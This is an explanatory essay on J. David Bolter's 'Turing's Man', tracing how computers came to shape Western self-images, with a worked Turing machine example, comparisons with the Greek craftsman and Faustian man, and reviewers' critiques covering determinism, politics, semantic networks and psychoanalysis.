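# J. David Bolter on "Turing's man": the human being as a processor of information

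## How Bolter thought a machine becomes a picture of ourselves

"Turing's man" is J. David Bolter's name for anyone who thinks of human beings as processors of information and of nature as information to be processed. He introduced it in *Turing's Man* (1984), a study of how computers were changing the way people in the West pictured themselves. The name comes from Alan Turing, the English mathematician who described an abstract computing machine in 1936, more than a decade before engineers built a programmable electronic one. In 1950 Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would often pass for a human being in a short typed conversation.

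Bolter was a professor of classics at the University of North Carolina and also held a master's degree in computer science. The philosopher A. J. Ayer (1984) remarked on this combination in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books. The order of the book's twelve chapters reflects both trainings. After the introduction, Bolter gives a history of earlier technologies and what people made of them. He then explains how computers work, with a chapter each on mathematics and logic, before discussing space, time and progress, language, memory, and the relation of creator to creation. He leaves artificial intelligence until chapter eleven, just before the conclusion. He covered some of the same material in an essay for the journal Daedalus in the summer of 1984.

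### Defining technologies

Bolter's theory starts from the observation that some technologies, which he called "defining technologies", affect how people think as well as how they work. Such a technology has links with a culture's science, philosophy or literature and is always available to serve as a "metaphor, example, model, or symbol", according to the definition that Lehmann-Haupt (1984) quoted from the book in a New York Times review. Practical importance alone doesn't qualify a technology. Bolter observed in his Daedalus essay, *Artificial Intelligence*, that Americans in 1984 depended on fertilizer, railroads and titanium. The computer was different because "a whole way of looking at the human mind" had come to depend on it.

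Bolter's history begins with Greek hand tools, above all the potter's wheel and the drop spindle, which is spun to twist fibre into thread. Plato closed the *Republic* with the Myth of Er, in which a soldier returns from the dead and describes the heavens turning on an enormous spindle. Aristotle often used the skilled craftsman as an analogy. Ayer found Bolter very convincing here, because weaving and pottery both impose form on matter, as does whatever makes the world what it is in Plato and Aristotle. Knox (2004), who summarised the book's first two chapters for a University of Chicago project on media theory, quotes Bolter's general conclusion that the ancients saw in their world the principles of manual technology "on a cosmic scale".

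In western Europe the weight-driven clock came next. Clocks divided time into arbitrary mathematical units. As Knox reports it, Bolter thought that this led thinkers to treat time as an abstract quantity, which in turn led to Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy and Kepler's laws. The philosophers Descartes and Leibniz compared human and animal bodies to clockwork, and craftsmen built machines that imitated living things. Bolter mentions the Jaquet-Droz automata, among them a mechanical boy that could write a message with pen and ink, and Vaucanson's duck, which quacked, ate and excreted. In the eighteenth century La Mettrie caused a scandal with *L'Homme-Machine*, where he argued that clockwork could explain minds too.

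The steam engine changed the picture of human beings from one of motion to one of power. People could think of the body as a heat engine that burns fuel and does work. Bolter links this stage to an obsession with dominating nature and to the damage the industrial revolution did to workers and the environment.

The computer comes last. In Knox's summary, the universe has gone from a living thing to a moving machine to a body of data that people can capture and compute. Earlier, philosophers had borrowed the metaphors, Plato from craftsmen and Descartes from clockmakers. Bolter noticed that in 1984 technologists were making the comparison themselves, and that computer specialists were offering to settle questions about knowledge, meaning and the mind.

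### The Turing machine

Bolter went back to Turing's 1936 paper to see what sort of picture the computer offers. Ayer relates that Bolter explained the Turing machine, an imaginary device, by comparing it to a game. The game is self-contained and starts from some initial data. The player applies a finite number of rules one after another, and one of the rules determines when the game is over. In Bolter's simple version, the board is a tape of cells, each of which holds a 0, a 1 or a blank. A marker shows which cell is under inspection. The machine is always in one of two states, and each move consists of writing a symbol in the marked cell, shifting the marker one cell left or right, and changing or keeping the state.

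These parts are enough to find out whether a row of symbols contains an even or an odd number of 1s. Call the two states Even and Odd. Six rules cover every situation that can arise:

| Current state | Symbol in the marked cell | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0 | right | Even |
| Even | 1 | 1 | right | Odd |
| Even | blank | 0 | none | stop |
| Odd | 0 | 0 | right | Odd |
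| Odd | 1 | 1 | right | Even |
| Odd | blank | 1 | none | stop |

Suppose the tape holds 1, 0, 1 and then blanks, with the marker on the first cell and the machine in state Even. The game takes four moves:

1. The marked cell holds 1. The machine leaves the 1 in place, moves right and switches to Odd.
2. The cell holds 0. The machine moves right and stays in Odd.
3. The cell holds 1. The machine moves right and switches back to Even.
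4. The cell is blank. The machine writes 0 and stops.

The tape now holds 1, 0, 1, 0. The last symbol is the answer, and 0 means that the number of 1s is even. The machine doesn't need to know what a number is to follow the rules in the table. The labels "Even" and "Odd" are there for human readers, and "A" and "B" would work just as well.

As Ayer says, a game like this isn't worth playing in itself, but every Turing machine works the same way. Computing the thrust that puts a spacecraft into orbit, one of Bolter's own examples, takes far more data and rules, but each step is still of the kind in the table. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can do the work of any individual one, so nobody needs to design a new machine for each new program.

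This helps explain why Bolter took the Turing machine as the model of an information processor. The steam engine had been a source of power, but the Turing machine produces none. It "merely moves its marker back and forth along its tape", as he put it in a passage that Ayer quotes. It has only symbols and rules, and both have counterparts in the mind if one chooses to look for them. In Bolter's account of the computer metaphor, thinking is the running of a program, and yesterday's thoughts, memories and sensations are the program's data. Researchers in artificial intelligence had turned this into a requirement, and accepted only step-by-step procedures working on digital information as explanations of the mind.

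The choice is somewhat ironic, because Turing's main purpose in 1936 was to show what such a machine could not do. He was looking for propositions that no mechanical procedure could decide.

### From the machine to the self-image

Bolter's essay and the passages that reviewers quote from his book give a fairly definite account of how people come to see themselves in a machine with a tape and a marker, though he never numbers the stages.

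Bolter began with the work computers did. They solved differential equations for engineers, handled billing and inventory for businesses, and controlled other machines in factories. People had used typewriters and adding machines for some of this work, but someone had to operate them. A programmer could load the code, start the computer and walk away. One program could fly the space shuttle from orbit to landing without the pilot's help. A program could even surprise the person who wrote it, though Bolter added that it usually did so by making a disastrous error. He thought this independence made the comparison with human beings "almost irresistible" to the millions of people who programmed for a living or as a hobby. If a machine can do what seemed characteristically human, the machine may be a little human, or human nature may always have been mechanical.

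People then begin to describe the mind in the computer's vocabulary. Psychologists in 1984 already spoke of visual "input" and linguistic "output", of storing and retrieving memories, and of encoding and decoding messages. People can use these terms without thinking of a particular computer, but Bolter insisted that the terms draw on the machine and would stop being convincing if people lost their excitement about it.

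Finally, people use the words about themselves. The psychologist Sherry Turkle, in a text on the website of the Ars Electronica festival, recalls a sixth-grader named Deborah whose school had just begun to teach programming. Deborah told her that when you program a computer, you put a little piece of your mind into it and "you come to see yourself differently". Deborah is only one child, and Turkle was not testing Bolter's theory, but the remark is a clear example of what he had in mind.

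Bolter's argument leads to Turing's man. The physicist John Ziman (1985), reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, quotes Bolter's claim that the computer, by promising or threatening to replace man, offers a new definition of him as an "information processor" and of nature as "information to be processed". Bolter calls those who accept this view Turing's men. The idea about nature comes from simulation, in which people build a small version of some part of the world inside the machine and try out different futures, such as what happens to a county's air if a refinery goes up nearby. Bolter suggests that people who do this all day begin to regard the real world as "simply one last run of the simulation".

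Bolter thought the risk extended beyond enthusiasts. In a sentence Ayer quotes from the book, he says that "we are all liable to become Turing's men", provided that our work with computers is "intimate and prolonged" and that we come to think and speak in the machine's terms. The second condition is very nearly the definition of a Turing's man, so his main claim is that long, close work with computers tends to produce that way of thinking. The word "liable" makes this a risk rather than a certainty, but Ayer complained that Bolter sometimes wrote as if everybody had already made the change, when plenty of people plainly had not.

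Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and critic of artificial intelligence, had a nearly opposite explanation. In a passage that Chun quotes in *Computers that Roar*, he traces the power of the computer metaphor to "only the vaguest understanding" of a difficult idea. In his account, the public has picked up the notion that a computer can carry out any procedure that comes in definite steps, and concludes that it can imitate man, nature and society to the extent that they are procedural. If he is right, the metaphor should flourish among people who have never programmed, whereas Bolter's explanation implies that it should be strongest in programmers. The two explanations can both be true of different people, and Weizenbaum's seems to apply partly to the psychologists Bolter describes, who talk about input and output with no machine at hand.

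Bolter's theory does not depend on whether computers can think. He called that debate "sterile", and he expected Turing's prediction for the year 2000 to fail. He asked instead "whether humans can and will take on the qualities of digital computers", in a passage from the book that the art exhibition documenta reprinted. He called this both the promise and the threat of the computer age. He also forecast that artificial intelligence would become more important as a way of looking at the mind "regardless of the success of the programs themselves" in imitating human thought. That goes slightly too far, because by his own account people begin to compare themselves to computers when machines do work that only people had done. Nobody would have been tempted to make the comparison if the machines had done nothing well.

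### Is this technological determinism?

Bolter may seem to treat machines as the only cause of historical change. Knox had this reaction, and at first glance thought the argument resembled the technological determinism of Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist. Knox went on to praise the book for how specifically it connects computers with culture. But a determinist could also draw specific connections, so this merit doesn't answer the charge of determinism.

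Chandler (1995), in *Technological or Media Determinism*, defines technological determinism as the view that technology is the sole or prime cause of changes in society. Hard determinists hold that a given technology makes certain social consequences inevitable, or at least highly probable. Soft determinists hold that it creates possibilities that a society may or may not take up. Chandler illustrates the soft version with the historian Lynn White's remark that a new device "merely opens a door". Scholars have mostly given up the hard version. Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, writes that determinism swept the humanities and social sciences after the Second World War and has since largely receded. But few scholars conclude that machines leave culture unchanged. *Philosophy of technology?* (2019) rejects determinism as a theory of history, but discusses the historian Thomas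 Hughes's example that the twentieth-century city could not have existed without electricity, steel buildings and elevators, and that living there transformed the people who moved in from the country.

Some of what Bolter wrote does sound like hard technological determinism. In the passage that Ziman quotes, "The computer is giving us a new definition of man", the machine acts and people are acted on. An article in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American society for computing, objects to the related habit of talking about the computer's "impact", which makes technical change sound like an asteroid that we can prepare for but never avert. The weakest link in Bolter's history seems to be the one from clocks to Copernicus and Kepler. Readers can find the spindle in Plato for themselves, but the claim that clocks led to a new astronomy is about causes, and establishing it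 would take much more than a resemblance between the two.

Still, Bolter was not a hard determinist, and his defence is stronger than Knox's first impression suggests. He wrote that man's view of his own nature has always been "conditioned in part by his contemporary technology", and a few pages later he named social conventions and the work of poets and philosophers as other influences. He said the computer was not solely responsible for the new psychology, and also credited structuralism, behavioural psychology and symbolic logic. He also wrote that thinking through technology, though old, had never yet become the dominant way of thinking in Western culture.

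Bolter sometimes describes influence running the other way, from culture to machines. The blog post *Pre-machine Clues to Post-machine Experience* (2008) reproduces a passage of the book in which he asks why the ancients never looked for new sources of power as later Europeans did. He answers that something in their outlook, "perhaps the reliance on slavery", kept them satisfied with the old ones. Though he doesn't use it as a defence, the computer also fits this pattern, because Turing's machine existed as logic on paper for years before it was built.

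So Bolter was at most a soft determinist, which fits his definition of a defining technology as something "available" to serve as a metaphor. But Chandler points out that once a writer admits that several causes interact, it becomes difficult to justify treating technology as the fundamental one. If poets, philosophers and social conventions also shape the self-image of an age, it is unclear why its typical inhabitant should be named after a computing machine. Bolter never says how large a part technology plays, and without some idea of that, it is hard to know what evidence would count against him.

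He met the same complaint again over his next book, *Writing Space* (1991), about computers and writing. According to *The Materiality of Literacy*, a journal review of the second edition, critics such as Christina Haas faulted him for treating technology as an autonomous force. In that edition, in 2001, he largely agreed, but maintained that a scholar may study one aspect of a change without cutting it off from the others. He wrote there that technologies do not determine the course of culture, because "they are not separate agents that can act on culture from the outside" (quoted in *The Replacement of Print*). His temperament may have changed less than his theory, since in an interview, *From writing space to designing mirrors* (2016), he described his view of the decline of close reading as "more accepting of the inevitability of certain kinds of cultural change".

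Even if everyone agreed on how much technology matters, this account of how a machine becomes a self-image would still not explain who picks the metaphor or why. Joerges (1990), in *Images of Technology in Sociology*, discusses Turkle's suggestion that computers resemble the inkblots of a Rorschach test, in which people see what they bring with them. He also discusses David Edge's argument that metaphors from control engineering help to establish and reinforce social control, because people who picture society as a control system tend to conclude that its institutions are defective and that it needs more central direction. On either view, what people get from a machine depends a great deal on what they wanted from it, or on what somebody else wanted them to believe. The phrase "in part" leaves room for such motives but does not explain them.

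## How Turing's man differs from the Greek craftsman and from Faustian man

Bolter described Turing's man largely by comparing him with the Greek craftsman at his wheel or spindle and with the Western European of the age of clocks and steam engines, whom Bolter called Faustian. According to a library catalogue's summary of his book, Bolter found that the outlook of the computer age is in many ways closer to that of the ancient world than to that of the Enlightenment.

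### Where "Faustian" comes from

The word "Faustian" comes from a German legend about Faust, a brilliant and successful scholar. He can't bear the limits of what he knows, so he sells his soul to the Devil in exchange for 24 years of knowledge and pleasure. In the early versions, the first of which was printed in 1587, the Devil then carries him off to Hell.

Goethe changed the moral in his play *Faust*, the first part of which he published in 1808. His Faust wants to find out what holds the world together at its core. Mephistopheles, the Devil's agent, bets that he can satisfy Faust, who doubts that anything can. Faust does terrible harm, but angels rescue him at the end of the second part, partly because he has never stopped striving, though the same restlessness damned the earlier Faust.

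In *The Decline of the West* (two volumes, 1918 and 1922), the German writer Oswald Spengler named Western civilisation after Faust. Genealogies of Modernity's *Oswald Spengler and the Singularity* explains that he thought each great culture had a "prime symbol", a conception of reality that shaped how ordinary people saw the world. For the Greeks and Romans it was the concrete body, with definite edges. For the "Faustian" West it was infinite space. Spengler saw this contrast in many parts of culture. A person can take in a Doric temple at a glance, while a Gothic cathedral seems to rise off the ground. Greek painters outlined bodies, while Rembrandt created space with light and shade. Spengler also thought that the Greeks had no idea of inner development, whereas Western people wrote memoirs and examined their consciences. This attention to inner life is close to what Bolter meant by depth,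 the hidden causes and motives beneath what people do.

It's unclear how much Bolter owed to Spengler. The notes to Bolter's Daedalus essay don't list Spengler, and Ayer, Ziman and Lehmann-Haupt don't mention him in their reviews of the book. But the two disagreed about whether a past culture's outlook can return. Spengler held that a culture's basic concepts belong to it alone and never recur, so a twentieth-century programmer could not recover any part of the Greek outlook. Bolter thought that an outlook depends partly on tools, so an old one can return when people start working in something like the old way.

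### The three figures side by side

The table sets out the comparison, with the feature of the computer that lies behind each trait of Turing's man.

| Trait | Greek craftsman | Faustian man | Turing's man | Feature of the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Accepts them and distrusts infinity | Strives for the infinite | Works within them | Finite memory and time |
| Space and time | Shapes with definite edges | Endless space, and time as an abstract quantity | Separate places and separate moments | Discrete cells and steps |
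| Knowledge | Skill in making things | Understanding of what lies beneath | Skill in getting the right answer | Closed rules |
| Results and motives | The finished work counts | Causes and motives count | The result counts | A required output |
| Commitment | Balance and proportion | Destiny | Options | Simulations that a user can rerun |

Bolter strongly emphasized limits. Ziman, in the London Review of Books, describes programming as a disciplined craft in which nobody can exceed the limits of time and memory. A machine with room for four decimal places stores one third as 0.3333, and three times that is 0.9999, not 1. More decimal places make the error smaller but don't remove it. Lehmann-Haupt credits the book with showing why computers "aren't really all that good at doing mathematics", since they can't handle infinity. That is fair about decimal arithmetic but wrong about mathematics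 as a whole, because a proof about infinitely many numbers is a finite string of symbols, and programs can write and check such proofs.

Chess is a better illustration. Bolter quotes the chess player David Levy, who put the number of possible games at more than 10<sup>120</sup>, far more than the atoms in the universe. Because that number is finite, a computer could in principle play perfectly by following every line to its end, but a single move would take millions of years. So programmers settle for methods that examine only some of the possibilities. Programs surpassed the grandmasters long ago, and they still don't work through all the games.

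Ayer, who reports the chess example in The New York Review of Books, gave finitude less weight than Bolter did, because the human brain also has a finite number of cells. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that finite size makes a computer inferior to a person. It is a weaker objection to Bolter's contrast, which is about how people see themselves, because Faustian man reached for the infinite even though his brain was finite too.

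Ayer's own account of the Turing machine raises a more awkward problem. Any actual tape is finite, but the concept sets no limit on the tape's length. Strictly, then, only the computers people build are short of memory. But this helps the comparison with Greece. Aristotle accepted that one can always go on counting but denied that anybody ever reaches a completed infinity. A tape that is always finite but can always be longer is infinite in the sense he allowed.

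Ayer thought a more important limit was that nobody had found an adequate formal theory of induction, the step from observed cases to a general conclusion. Bolter had compared the Turing machine to a self-contained game. Ayer's point raises the question of how much human reasoning fits into a game whose rules are all fixed in advance.

The case for a return to Greece is weaker for space and time. Ziman quotes Bolter's description of the digital program as "discrete, conventional, finite, isolated", and contrasts it with the world we live in, which is continuous, infinite and totally connected. A Turing machine's tape has nothing between one cell and the next, and nothing happens between one step and the next, whereas a potter's clay and the turning of the wheel are continuous. Bolter himself traces the habit of cutting time into equal units to the European clock, so here Turing's man looks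 more like an heir of the West. Ziman adds that Bolter's complaint about the computer applies to every scientific theory, since every theorist selects some features of the world and draws a boundary around them. Newton did so with only his calculus and long arithmetic.

The comparison with the Greek craftsman is most persuasive when applied to knowledge. In a passage that Lehmann-Haupt quotes, Bolter says that for Turing's man knowledge is "a process, a skill", and Lehmann-Haupt likens it to the ancient arts of spinning and throwing a pot. We find out whether someone can throw a pot by looking at the pot. In the same way, a person or a computer knows something only if they can "produce the right answer when asked the right question". This knowledge is operational, meaning that it makes no reference to what lies behind the answer. The Turing machine suits it well because only what is on the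 tape counts when the computation ends.

The last row of the table comes from simulation, which lets a planner try out a city with one refinery, two or none. Bolter describes this as educated trial and error, "balancing one option against another", and contrasts it with the work of a mathematician, who wants an exact solution and a proof. He thought the habit affected character. In a passage of the book quoted by Lehmann-Haupt, he writes that Turing's man "does not speak of 'destiny' but rather of 'options'" and is not "a possessed soul" as Faustian man so often was. Bolter drew political conclusions from this lack of intensity.

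Faust's pact contrasts vividly with thinking in options, since he could sign it only once. But a city can't build its refinery provisionally either. Thinking in options describes how people behave before they decide, not how firmly they will hold to the decision afterwards. It is also not obviously a Greek trait, since in the Greek play *Oedipus Rex* a man meets his fate by trying to avoid it.

### Analysing in order to act

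In a passage Ziman quotes, Bolter wrote that Turing's man has traits from both the Greek craftsman and Faustian man, and that "the very combination of these traits makes him different from either". His main inheritance from Faustian man is analysis, the habit of taking a problem apart. Lehmann-Haupt quotes Bolter's view that computer man "retains and even extends" this habit. A programmer has to break a task into steps so small that a machine with no understanding of the task can carry them out, which takes more thorough analysis than most philosophers have ever had to do.

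However, Faustian man took things apart to understand them fully, whereas Turing's man, according to Bolter, "analyzes not primarily to understand but to act".

Bolter's Daedalus essay contrasts the specialist in artificial intelligence with the physicist and the Freudian. The more a physicist understands about subatomic particles, the stranger the world becomes and the further he has to look. A Freudian who probes the mind also finds that the task has no end. The specialist in artificial intelligence does "reach bottom", and almost at once, because he is finished when he has turned an experience into data that his program can process. He could look further, but Faustian depth, in the words Lehmann-Haupt quotes from the book, "adds nothing to the program's operational success".

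This last claim is too strong. Someone with a long record of high tides in a harbour can predict tomorrow's without having heard of gravity. But if the town plans to build a barrier across the harbour mouth, the record is no longer enough, and someone who knows why water rises and falls is much more likely to get the right answer. Understanding often helps when the question changes, so a Turing's man who cared only about results would have a practical reason to want some depth. He would still lack Faust's wish to have it whether or not it was useful.

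Bolter also had to explain how a product of modern science could encourage an ancient way of thinking. The answer seems to be that people can use a computer without knowing the science needed to make one. A chip involves a vast amount of physics and chemistry, but, as Ziman observes, the user need not think about it any more than about the physiology of his own heart and lungs. Lehmann-Haupt likewise suggests that Turing's man may be content with the surface of things, like the Greeks, because the machine's inner workings are inaccessible. Faustian scientists studied what lay beneath the surface, and the people who came after them could practise a craft using the results. Lehmann-Haupt adds that he found the computer far less mysterious after reading Bolter, so users can learn how it works if they want to, though most have no need to.

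In a passage that Ziman quotes, Bolter includes himself in "the last generation of the Western European mentality", people who still live by fading ideals and must accept that "electronic man" will not fully share their view of self and world.

### Does the contrast hold?

Ziman doubted Bolter's comparison with the Greek craftsman. Bolter suggests that Greek pottery and temple architecture, like programming, were crafts in which nobody could break a rule, and Ziman asked whether this was true. It probably wasn't true in the same way, because a potter can correct a faulty wall with a thumb, whereas one wrong symbol may wreck a program.

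The Greek philosophers are a bigger difficulty. According to the catalogue summary of Bolter's book, the classical philosopher and the programmer both believe that results matter more than motives. Aristotle is a poor example of this. In the *Metaphysics* he ranks master craftsmen above manual workers because the masters know the causes of what they do. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that the products of a craft need only be good in themselves, but that a person acts virtuously only if he also chooses the act for its own sake.

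The contrast with Faustian man has a similar weakness, because Faust also wanted to act. Early in Goethe's play, he translates the Gospel of John and rejects "In the beginning was the Word" in favor of "In the beginning was the deed". He spends his last years on a scheme to win land from the sea. Lehmann-Haupt describes the Western European ideal as a quest for "power through knowledge", and power surely concerns results. Faustian man and Turing's man therefore both want to get things done, and the contrast between them has to rest on whether they also value understanding for its own sake.

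A German title also complicates the contrast. Bolter's *Der digitale Faust* ("The Digital Faust"), published in Stuttgart in 1990 and subtitled "Philosophy of the Computer Age" in German, is almost certainly the German edition of *Turing's Man*. The name is odd for Turing's man, who is supposed to have outgrown Faust, though it suits his analytical side. Perhaps the publisher only wanted a name that every German reader would know. The title of Dotzler's (1990) newspaper review, *Im Anfang war die Zahl* ("In the beginning was the number"), apparently plays on the Gospel scene in *Faust*.

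In chapter after chapter, on space, time, memory, logic, language and creativity, Bolter finds that the computer is both the climax of Western technology and a return to ancient Greece. Lehmann-Haupt called this pattern slightly repetitious and eventually predictable. He also remarked that Bolter may seem to be "overburdening a few simple metaphors", though he thought the concreteness of the argument made up for it. It doesn't entirely, because the Greek and Faustian ancestors are so different that almost any trait of the computer will resemble one or the other, as when accepting limits counts as Greek and analysis as Faustian. Bolter would have had a stronger case if he had said beforehand which traits ought to come from which side, and why.

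The founders of artificial intelligence are perhaps the hardest case for Bolter, because their aims don't sound like an acceptance of limits. By his own account, Marvin Minsky and his colleagues had spoken twenty years earlier of replacing the human mind, a "meat machine", with more efficient electronic models, and of "creating nothing less than a new species for the planet". In the book, as Ziman quotes it, Bolter places their work in an age-old project by which man tries to rise above his natural "status". Pygmalion, the sculptor of Greek legend whose statue came to life, belongs to the same project, so the wish to make a human being is older than Faust. But Pygmalion wanted one woman, which is a smaller ambition than creating a new species.

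In one respect the founders of artificial intelligence did resemble Turing's man, since they judged their work by results. Minsky defined the field by its machines' ability to do tasks for which a person would need intelligence. The founders seem to have combined Faust's ambition with a craftsman's test of whether the work was good. This mixture matters because Bolter expected long and intimate work with computers to produce Turing's men, and hardly anyone had worked with computers longer or more intimately than the founders. He might have answered that they, like him, belonged to the last Faustian generation. He did predict that artificial intelligence would lose its "messianic quality" once the culture had absorbed the computer. In that case the purest Turing's men would appear later, among people who took the computer for granted.

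## What the computer metaphor gains and what it loses

In the last chapter of *Turing's Man*, Bolter expects the computer metaphor to make people more modest and less dangerous, but also shallower. Long passages of the chapter appear in Dutch translation in *Hoe gevaarlijk is de mens van Turing* ("How dangerous is Turing's man?"), a review that the Flemish journal Streven published in 1986–87.

Bolter thought the greatest benefit of computers might be that working with them leads people to accept limits. Computers arrived in the last and most wasteful decades of Western economic growth, but a programmer's first task is to make do with the memory and time available. Bolter hoped that people who worked this way would stop trying to solve every problem through growth and take more care of scarce resources.

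Programmers economise within a given machine, but they also ask for a bigger one when they can. Ziman observed in the London Review of Books that scientists kept wanting calculations too large for their computers. People who expect the limit to rise in a year or two can wait, so they have little reason to economise.

Bolter also saw new ways to think about freedom and creativity. He wrote that a programmer invents his world more than he discovers it. *Alles veilig* ("All safe"), another Dutch-language review, connects the experience of using computers with a general outlook in which every solution is one of several and others keep replacing it. The drawback, according to Bolter, is that the programmer learns nothing from his world except what he put there. That seems too pessimistic, since people invented the rules of chess, which fit on a page, and have been learning from them for centuries.

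In a passage that Ayer quotes in The New York Review of Books, Bolter predicted that our becoming Turing's men would bring "the most complete integration of humanity and technology" in the history of Western cultures. Ayer agreed, and had his own reason for welcoming it. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead had argued that seventeenth-century science split nature into the particles that physics describes and the colours, sounds and feelings that seemed to exist only in the mind. Ayer thought Bolter could fairly claim that this split was closing. He wrote that people's sympathies should widen if they recognise their kinship with nature.

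Ayer doesn't explain how the computer helps. Presumably, because a running program is both a physical process in a circuit and something like reasoning, reasoning no longer looks separate from matter. But Whitehead's split was also about colours and feelings, and Ayer found it hard to attribute an inner life to machines.

### Would Turing's man follow a dictator?

Bolter's most surprising forecast was political. He suspected that computers were incompatible with totalitarianism, at least in its classic form. In the passage that Lehmann-Haupt quotes, he concedes that an age without Faustian intensity may produce no Michelangelo or Goethe, but says it is also less likely to produce a Hitler or a Napoleon. Totalitarian leaders had harnessed the Faustian will for their own ends, and Bolter asked, "What if the will is lacking?" He also thought the computer age had barely touched the autocratic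 states of Eastern Europe for a reason: those states depend on absolute devotion to a party line, and computers weaken it. If there was a political danger, he thought it was a new kind of anarchy.

Lehmann-Haupt wondered whether this was "whistling past the graveyard", though he found some plain sense in it. The reviewer in Streven asked whether such regimes would not be even more efficient with obliging officials who were good with computers and never thought things through. Bolter had made part of this objection himself when he admitted that computers make it much easier to give orders down a hierarchy.

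The American media critic Neil Postman later argued in *Technopoly* (1992) that computers strengthen bureaucracies because an official can present a decision as the machine's and nobody has to answer for it. His example was Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps. Postman suggested that if Eichmann had been able to say that a battery of computers had directed them there, he might never have had to account for it.

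This seems to be the weakest part of Bolter's case. He was thinking of leaders and their fervent followers, but a dictatorship also needs clerks, and someone who only asks whether the job got done would be well suited to that work. Eastern Europe was poor evidence because the scarcity of computers there was little guide to what the regimes would do with more of them. Authoritarian governments have since readily adopted computers, for surveillance among other purposes.

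Postman came close to agreeing with Bolter about greatness when he remarked that there are no "great computerers" as there are great writers and painters. But there are no great pencillers either, because we call writers great for what they write, whatever tool they use.

### A shopping trip as a network

Most of the losses Bolter feared are losses of depth. His Daedalus essay shows how they come about, with a programmer who wants to give a computer some knowledge of shopping. The programmer writes "shopping" in a circle at the top of a sheet of paper. Below it he draws a circle for each kind of shopping and joins each one to the first by a line. He then divides each kind into actions, and the actions into smaller actions. Some actions belong to several kinds of trip, so the lines begin to meet. A small part of the drawing might look like this:

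```
                         (shopping)
                      /       |       \
              (food)      (clothes)   (medicine)
            /        \        |        /
  (get a basket)       (drive the car)
         |                 /      \
(load vegetables)  (start the car)  (turn onto main street)
```

The programmer can add one person's memories of shopping as more circles. He then copies the drawing into the computer. Each circle becomes a string of bits, and each line becomes a pointer, which gives the location of another string.

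Each circle in the network contains only a label. If someone asks what shopping for food and shopping for clothes have in common, the program follows the lines down from both circles, finds that they meet at "drive the car", and prints those words. If the programmer had labelled that circle "K17", the program would have followed the same lines to the same place. Bolter wrote that meaning lies "entirely in the interconnections". In a passage of the book quoted in Streven's *Het tijdperk van de computer* ("The age of the computer"), he called the symbols in such networks essentially empty, without resonance or depth.

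Bolter concluded that in artificial intelligence "the mind is a graph", and anything hidden or unspoken is left out. Feelings can be included, but only with explicit links to the rest. A widower might drive past the nearest supermarket every Saturday to one farther away because he used to go there with his wife. If he has never noticed the reason, he can't tell the programmer, and the graph will show him driving farther for no reason. If the programmer guesses the reason, he can add a circle labelled "grief", but it will be the same kind of element as the circle labelled "get a basket".

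Ziman's point that every scientific theory also selects and simplifies partly answers the objection. The network's omissions count against it only if they matter to what we want to explain. But it omits motives, which matter a great deal if we want to know why people do things.

Ziman agreed that computer simulation is superficial, and gave weather forecasting as an example. The computer starts from temperature, pressure and wind at a network of points around the globe, calculates how they will affect one another, and produces a good map of the weather a couple of days ahead. A person looking at the map sees a front coming in from the Atlantic, but Ziman thought the computer could report the front only if people had programmed it to recognise one. So a simulation can include immense detail and still miss the larger pattern.

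Bolter recounts that the United States spent about $20 million on machine translation and gave up in the mid-1960s because the programs couldn't handle the context of a word or sentence. Programs that learn from large quantities of text now translate well, so the problem was more the hand-written rules than computers themselves.

The metaphor also leaves out part of history. For Turing's man, Bolter wrote, history is the development of techniques for mastering nature, and it would have gone steadily forward if ambitious rulers and superstitious subjects hadn't interfered. A historian would want to explain the ambition and the superstition too.

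### Freud's mind and the programmer's

Bolter contrasted the network with psychoanalysis, which he called perhaps the most influential psychology of the previous hundred years. Freud placed the id, the source of instinct, beneath the more rational ego and superego. The analyst looks for repressed childhood memories, but nobody can uncover the whole id. The programmer's network has no such lower level. Programmers had even tried to simulate paranoia and schizophrenia, which they regarded as special versions of information processing. Bolter quoted Minsky's remark that once we really understand the proof of a theorem, "its content seems to become trivial".

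Turkle met the same contrast in a class she taught at MIT in 1981, which she describes in *Whither Psychoanalysis in a Computer Culture* (2002). The students had read Freud on a chairman who opened a session of parliament by declaring it closed. Freud took the slip as a sign of mixed feelings about the meeting. A computer science student objected that in the mind's dictionary "closed" is "open" with a minus sign, and the sign had dropped out. "There has been a power surge," she said. "No problem." The student's account explains how such a slip could happen, but not why it happened to that word at that moment. Freud's account offers a reason, though it is much harder to check.

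Yet Turkle didn't think that computers always favour the shallower explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Psychoanalysis* (1988), also published in Daedalus, she recalled that most American psychologists in the 1950s were behaviourists, who could study remembering but considered it unscientific to talk about "the memory". According to the psychologist George Miller, this became embarrassing once engineers had built machines with memories. Bolter had counted behavioural psychology among the computer's allies, but in Turkle's account the computer helped to defeat it. The computer metaphor therefore had less depth than Freud's psychology, but more than the behaviourism it displaced in American universities.

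Turkle also pointed out that the kind of program Bolter described, with explicit symbols and rules, was only one branch of artificial intelligence. Another branch went back to the perceptron, a pattern-recognition machine of the late 1950s. She compared it to a thousand simple-minded weather forecasters who vote on whether it will rain, with each vote weighted by the forecaster's past record. Suppose there are three forecasters, with weights of 5, 2 and 2. If the first predicts rain and the others predict a dry day, rain wins by 5 to 4. If the first is then wrong several times and its weight falls to 3, the same votes give a dry day, by 4 to 3. The answer comes from the whole set of weights, although nobody has written a rule about rain and no forecaster has the concept of it.

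By the 1980s researchers had revived this approach under the name "connectionism", and Turkle thought it could reopen a dialogue with psychoanalysis. Some analysts had come to describe the mind as a society of inner figures formed from our relationships with other people. Minsky, whom Bolter had quoted against the idea of depth, was now describing the mind as a society too. He regarded Freud as a colleague and argued that there could be no intelligence without repression, because the mind needs censors to keep its contradictory voices in check.

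Minsky's censors also show a gap in Bolter's argument about the shopping network. Explicit symbols let the programmer read everything in the simulation, but they do not rule out an unconscious. A programmer could let the widower's memory of his wife affect where he drives, but block the part of the program that answers questions from reaching it. The programmer could then read a memory that is hidden from the simulated widower.

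The neural networks behind today's chatbots learn their weights from examples, as the perceptron did. Researchers have to probe a trained network to find out how it produces its answers, so Bolter's remark that the specialist reaches bottom "almost immediately" no longer fits such systems.

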